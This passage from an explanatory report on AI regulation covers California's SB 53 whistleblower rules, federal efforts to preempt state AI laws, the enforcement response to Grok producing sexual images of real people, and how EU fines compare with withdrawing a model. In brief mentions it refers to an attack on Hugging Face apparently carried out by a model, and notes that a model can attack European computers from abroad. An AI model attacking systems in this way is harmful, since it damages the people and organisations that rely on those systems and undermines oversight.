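Suppose Cedar dismisses a tester a week after she tells the Attorney General about the six days. In court, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. Cedar must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The judge can order temporary relief, which remains in force during an appeal, and can make Cedar pay her legal fees if she wins.

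A large developer that receives a report through its anonymous internal channel must send monthly updates to the person who made it and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. The developer does not have to share the report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses. These rules do not protect a software engineer with no responsibility for safety incidents, or a tester who goes to a newspaper. Some other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations but may not help someone who reports a danger that involves no violation.

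The protection against retaliation also covers employees of small frontier developers, so an employee could sue Birch even though SB 53's civil penalty does not apply to it.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Congress could override SB 53. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, and asked for a proposal for a federal law that would displace state laws that conflict with his policy.

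An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The federal government can stop California from enforcing SB 53 only through an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. State officials were still applying SB 53 in the summer of 2026, when they concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a court strikes down one provision, the others remain in force. Cal OES may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses to follow such a rule and then breaks it has violated SB 53, so California could penalise the breach. SB 53 also bars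 California's cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A bill that only removes state rules will probably get less support in the new Congress. A federal law that replaces them with stronger duties might get more, and could still displace SB 53. Developers that want a single national rule have some reason to accept such a law.

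### The Grok images and the use of other laws

The best-known failure of safeguards in early 2026 involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which people use through the social network X. Users had Grok turn photographs of real people into sexual images, some of which may have been child sexual abuse material. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). That law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

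California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into xAI on 14 January and two days later sent the company a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images. He relied on state laws against sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and unfair competition.

Neither authority could have done much with the rules on frontier models. The AI Office had no enforcement powers over models until August. SB 53 was already in force, but the images fell far short of its definition of catastrophic risk. Both authorities therefore used laws that cover the content or the platform that spreads it.

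Such laws have a practical advantage, because an official can show an illegal image to a judge without first proving that the developer's tests fell short of the state of the art. But enforcement depends on an illegal image already existing, so it usually comes too late. A penalty cannot undo the harm to the person in an image that has circulated, and no legislator would want to wait for a completed attack before examining whether a model helps with biological weapons. The EU's ban on systems that lack adequate safeguards against such images, in effect since 2 December 2026, is partly preventive.

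### Fines or withdrawal

The maximum penalties under EU and California law differ greatly for a large company. For a small company, the EU maximum is €15 million, because the law applies that amount when the percentage of turnover would be lower.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum EU fine | California's maximum per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million (5% of turnover) | None, because revenue is below $500 million |
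| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million (3% of turnover) | $1 million |

The European rule's two limits, 3% of turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that turnover, the maximum fine stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. California instead exempts smaller developers from its penalty. The first company in the table would be exempt at any recent exchange rate, unless affiliates brought its revenue above $500 million.

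For the second company, California's maximum fine for one violation is about 0.005% of annual turnover, or less than half an hour of revenue. Leaving exchange rates aside, the Attorney General would need to prove about 600 violations, each with the maximum fine, to match the maximum European fine. Actual fines will usually be much lower than these maximums. In Europe, they depend on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

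Compared with 3% of turnover, losing the European market could cost far more. If a company earns a share s of its worldwide revenue from a model's customers in the EU, withdrawing that model costs it as much revenue as the maximum fine after

days = 365 × 0.03 ÷ s

This takes about 44 days if s is 25% and about 110 days if s is 10%. The formula ignores customers who switch to another of the company's models, which would reduce the loss, and customers who leave for good, which would increase it. According to Help Net Security, Edwin Weijdema of the data-backup company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks having to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a one-time penalty.

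Withdrawing a model also addresses the danger directly. A company can pay a fine and leave an unsafe model online, and the case over the fine may take years. The US order to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly a developer can disable a hosted model when a government requires it.

But a threat works only if companies believe the authority will carry it out. Withdrawing a leading model would disrupt European hospitals, banks and software firms that had built products on it, and would probably provoke the US government. AP notes that earlier European fines on American technology companies had already annoyed President Trump. Developers may therefore reasonably expect the Commission to withdraw a model only in a clear emergency. A threat to restrict a model is more credible. For example, the Commission could ask a provider to switch off the model's ability to run programs or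 use the internet for European customers, while leaving ordinary chat available.

Withdrawal would not have helped much against the attack on Hugging Face either. A developer cannot withdraw a research model it never put on the market, and a model unavailable in the EU can still attack European computers from a server in California. Companies may also respond to strict enforcement by releasing models later in Europe, or not at all, which protects them from European enforcement but does not make their tests more secure.

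If a released model has weak safeguards, the threat of having it restricted or withdrawn will probably influence the company more than a fine would, especially if the Commission is willing to use interim measures. Fines are more useful earlier in the process, because the AI Office depends on what companies tell it about their tests, incidents and security. A possible fine of up to €600 million for a misleading answer gives a large company a strong reason to check its answers before sending them. The Commission could make that threat credible, with limited political backlash, by evaluating a few models itself and comparing the results with what their developers reported.
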